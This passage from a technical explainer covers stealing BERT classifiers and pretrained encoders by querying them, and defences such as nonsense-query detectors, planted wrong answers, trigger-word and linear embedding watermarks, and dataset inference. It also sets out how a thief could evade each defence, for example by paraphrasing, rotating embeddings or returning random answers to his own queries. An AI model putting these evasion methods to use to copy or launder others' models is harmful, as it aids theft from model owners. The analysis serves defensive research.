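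Nonsense queries are the obvious sign of theft from the BERT classifiers. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector to tell real task inputs from the attacker's Wikipedia-based ones, using the victim's scores and last-layer features. When the detector flags a query, the service returns a random answer. On test sets with equal numbers of real and fake inputs, the detector was right 99.3% of the time for MNLI and 98.8% for SQuAD. It did about as well on lists of random words, which it hadn't trained on, but its accuracy fell to 87.4% on real MNLI inputs with their words shuffled.

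A real service wouldn't receive equal numbers of fake and honest queries. If 1% of queries are fake and the detector misclassifies 0.7% of each kind, which matches its 99.3% accuracy, then about 41% of the queries it flags come from honest customers, who get random answers to them.

Krishna and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would get past the detector in one of two ways. The attacker could send real inputs when these are easy to find, as they are for a single-sentence classifier. MeaeQ's queries, for example, are ordinary Wikipedia sentences about the right subject. The attacker could also search for nonsense that the detector accepts, since it was trained on only one kind. Krishna and colleagues didn't run either attack, so a good argument supports the detector's failure, but no measurement does.

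### Planted answers

The second defence in the BERT study helps the owner prove a theft rather than prevent it. The service returns wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and keeps a record of them. A network trained on the answers tends to memorise some of the wrong ones, so the owner can later send the same queries to a suspect model and check whether it repeats them.

On MNLI, a copy trained on answers with this watermark reproduced 52.8% of the planted answers after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on unaltered answers. The watermark lowered the three-pass copy's accuracy by only half a point, so the thief would hardly notice it. On SQuAD, the copy's answers matched the planted ones with an F1 score of 16.9 after three passes and 76.3 after ten.

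This defence does nothing against a thief who keeps his copy to himself. Krishna and colleagues suggest, but do not test, several ways a thief who sells his copy could evade it. He could fine-tune the copy again on other queries, extract a second copy from the first, or use a training method that limits how much the network learns from any single example. Most simply, he could keep a list of the queries he sent and return random answers to exactly those.

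### Watermarks in an encoder

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) watermarks an encoder with a secret vector, because an encoder has no labels to falsify. The owner picks a vector of 256 random numbers and covers 35% of each of 100 photographs with a pattern. The owner then fine-tunes the encoder together with a small decoder network. The decoder should turn the encoder's embeddings of the marked photographs, but not those of ordinary images, into vectors that point in the same direction as the secret one.

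To test a suspect, the owner sends it the 100 photographs and runs the decoder on the embeddings it returns. If more than half of the results have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the secret vector, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy. Two unrelated random vectors of 256 numbers have a similarity near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 0.5 is a strict threshold.

The watermark survives theft only because the owner simulates a theft while fine-tuning the encoder. He trains a copy as a thief would and adjusts the pattern and decoder until they also work on that copy. In nine thefts, three from each of three watermarked encoders, the share of photographs that passed the watermark check was between 0.90 and 1.00. Without the simulation it was 0.00, although the stolen copy of one encoder still performed well enough to be useful to a thief.

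The nine real thefts closely resembled the simulated one. All used STL10 photographs and cosine distance, and six also used the same architecture, a ResNet-50. Cong and colleagues didn't report test results for a thief who queried the marked encoders with other kinds of images.

There is little evidence on how often the method would make false accusations. The three unmarked encoders all scored 0.00, but the owner had trained the decoder to reject exactly those encoders. Testing each marked encoder with the other two owners' keys was a better check, and all six tests also gave 0.00. Six tests without an error can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, though it helps that every score was far below the threshold. The test narrowly missed one marked encoder after the researchers set 40% of its weights to zero, because its score fell to 0.50 and detection requires a score above one half.

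Dziedzic and colleagues tried a different watermark, training their encoder to preserve whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees, which contrastive training doesn't normally require. A small predictor could recover this from a stolen copy's embeddings significantly better than chance, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a copy made with 10,000 queries. It did no better than chance on one independently trained encoder. But the p-value shows only that the copy's embeddings contain information about rotation. An independent encoder pre-trained to predict rotations, which is a known method, might well be wrongly flagged as stolen.

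To check for either watermark, the owner needs embeddings from the suspect encoder. If the thief uses the stolen encoder inside a traffic-sign service that returns only labels, the owner can't do this.

Text encoders can carry watermarks too. In EmbMarker, an earlier scheme, the provider shifts the embedding of any text that contains certain secret trigger words, and a copy trained on these embeddings reproduces the shift. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, found that paraphrasing defeats such schemes in most cases. The attacker rewords each text several ways, which can remove the trigger words, and trains on the average of the resulting embeddings. Shetty's replacement, WET, applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding, regardless of which words the text contains. To test a suspected copy, the owner reverses the transformation on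 its embeddings and checks whether they match the original encoder's. The thesis reports near-perfect verification even after paraphrasing.

A thief could respond by rotating his copy's vectors before selling them, which wouldn't affect buyers who train new heads. Reversing the owner's transformation would then no longer recover the original vectors. The owner could fit a linear map to undo the rotation, but the map would also absorb the watermark, because the watermark is linear too. The owner could then show only that the two encoders are similar.

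### Training data as evidence

An owner who didn't plant a watermark can still use the training data as evidence of theft. *Dataset Inference* (2021) starts from the observation that a stolen classifier is more confident about the victim's training examples than about other examples of the same kind. It inherits this confidence from the victim's model, even though the thief never had the training data.

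Encoders make this harder because they have no confidence scores and memorise less. When Dziedzic and colleagues compared an encoder's loss on training and test images, the signal was much weaker than for classifiers. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, got a stronger one by looking at how the embeddings are distributed. Their test needs an arbitrator, such as a court's expert, with access to the suspect encoder and the owner's private data:

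1. Split the private training images into two parts and compute the suspect's embeddings for all of them.
2. Fit a probability distribution (a mixture of Gaussians) to the embeddings of one part.
3. Calculate how likely that distribution makes the embeddings of the other part, and those of test images that the owner never trained on.
4. If the training images are significantly more likely, with p < 0.05, conclude that the encoder is stolen. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

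The owner can run the test without retraining anything, which is a large advantage over watermarks when the encoder was expensive to train. The paper reports that the test distinguished stolen encoders from independent ones on five image datasets, even when the thief shuffled the features or transformed them linearly.

At a threshold of 0.05, the test will flag up to 5% of innocent encoders as stolen if its assumptions hold, so an owner who tests twenty of them has up to a 64% chance of accusing at least one. A court would presumably want a much smaller p-value.

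A small p-value is evidence of theft only if two assumptions hold. First, the test images must come from the same source as the training images. If the owner took the test images later with a better camera, they could score as less typical than the training images even on an encoder that wasn't stolen. Second, the training images must be private. If two companies trained on the same photographs from the web, the test could wrongly indicate that each had stolen the other's encoder.

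### Two honest models from one encoder

If two insurers download the same public encoder and fine-tune it to sort their own claims, their models will resemble each other even though neither copied the other's. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a test based on similar weights would flag nearly every model built on the encoder as stolen.

Comparing answers is no better. On test questions, the five SQuAD models that Krishna and colleagues trained with different random seeds were more alike (an average F1 of 90.4) than the stolen copy and its victim (86.6). Any threshold low enough to catch the thief would have caught the honest models too. (They shared their training data as well as their encoder, so two insurers' models would be less alike.)

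A resemblance that the shared encoder can't explain would prove copying. Meaningless queries help because their answers are partly arbitrary. On new Wikipedia-based nonsense questions, the thief's copy matched its victim little better than the honest models matched each other (59.2 against 53.0). But on a sample of the questions it had trained on, an unwatermarked copy gave the victim's answers with an F1 of 96.7. An owner who keeps query logs can therefore test a suspect model by sending it an account's old queries, even if the owner never planted a watermark. This test wouldn't work as well if the thief had used real questions, because honest models agree on those anyway.

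Planted wrong answers are even stronger evidence. In the MNLI experiment, 0.1% of the queries, about 393, received planted answers, and the three-pass copy repeated about 207 of them. A model that wasn't stolen and chose among the three labels at random would match about 131, with a standard deviation of 9. A thief can evade both tests by returning random answers to the queries he sent to the victim model.

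The owner can also test whether a suspect model was trained on his private data, but it has to be the data he used for fine-tuning. Every model built on the public encoder inherits what the encoder learned from its pre-training images, so a test with those images would also flag the honest insurer's model. If both companies fine-tuned on the same public dataset, that dataset can't serve as evidence either.

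Each of these tests should compare the suspect with models legitimately built on the same encoder, because comparing it with an unrelated network makes it look stolen for reasons other than theft. *SSLGuard* comes close to a proper control, since each unmarked encoder is the direct parent of the marked one and returns almost the same embeddings, yet scores 0.00. A model that someone else had fine-tuned from that parent would be a better control, because the decoder wouldn't have been trained on its embeddings.

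### Hiding the base encoder

The owner of a downstream model can also keep secret which public encoder it uses. This doesn't make the service worse for customers, but it protects the model mainly when the encoder is frozen. The attacker then needs the exact encoder to solve for the head, and a copy trained on the wrong one can match the victim's predictions much less often.

A frozen encoder is also the easiest kind to identify. The attacks by Fu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues usually succeeded when the right encoder was among the candidates, so an obscure encoder protects better than a popular one.

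Fine-tuning makes it harder for an attacker to identify the pre-trained encoder, but it also gives the attacker less reason to try. Krishna and colleagues call matching the victim's architecture a secondary concern, because a strong encoder can make up for a mismatch. Changing the encoder protects the owner against the algebraic attack even if the attacker knows which encoder the owner started from.

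An owner who wants to keep a frozen encoder could try to stop an attacker from identifying it. The matching images in Fu and colleagues' attack look nothing like photographs, so a detector like the one for nonsense text might recognise them. If the service answered every such image with "not a traffic sign", no candidate's images would get the same label as the original photographs, and the attacker would learn nothing until he found matching images that the detector accepts.
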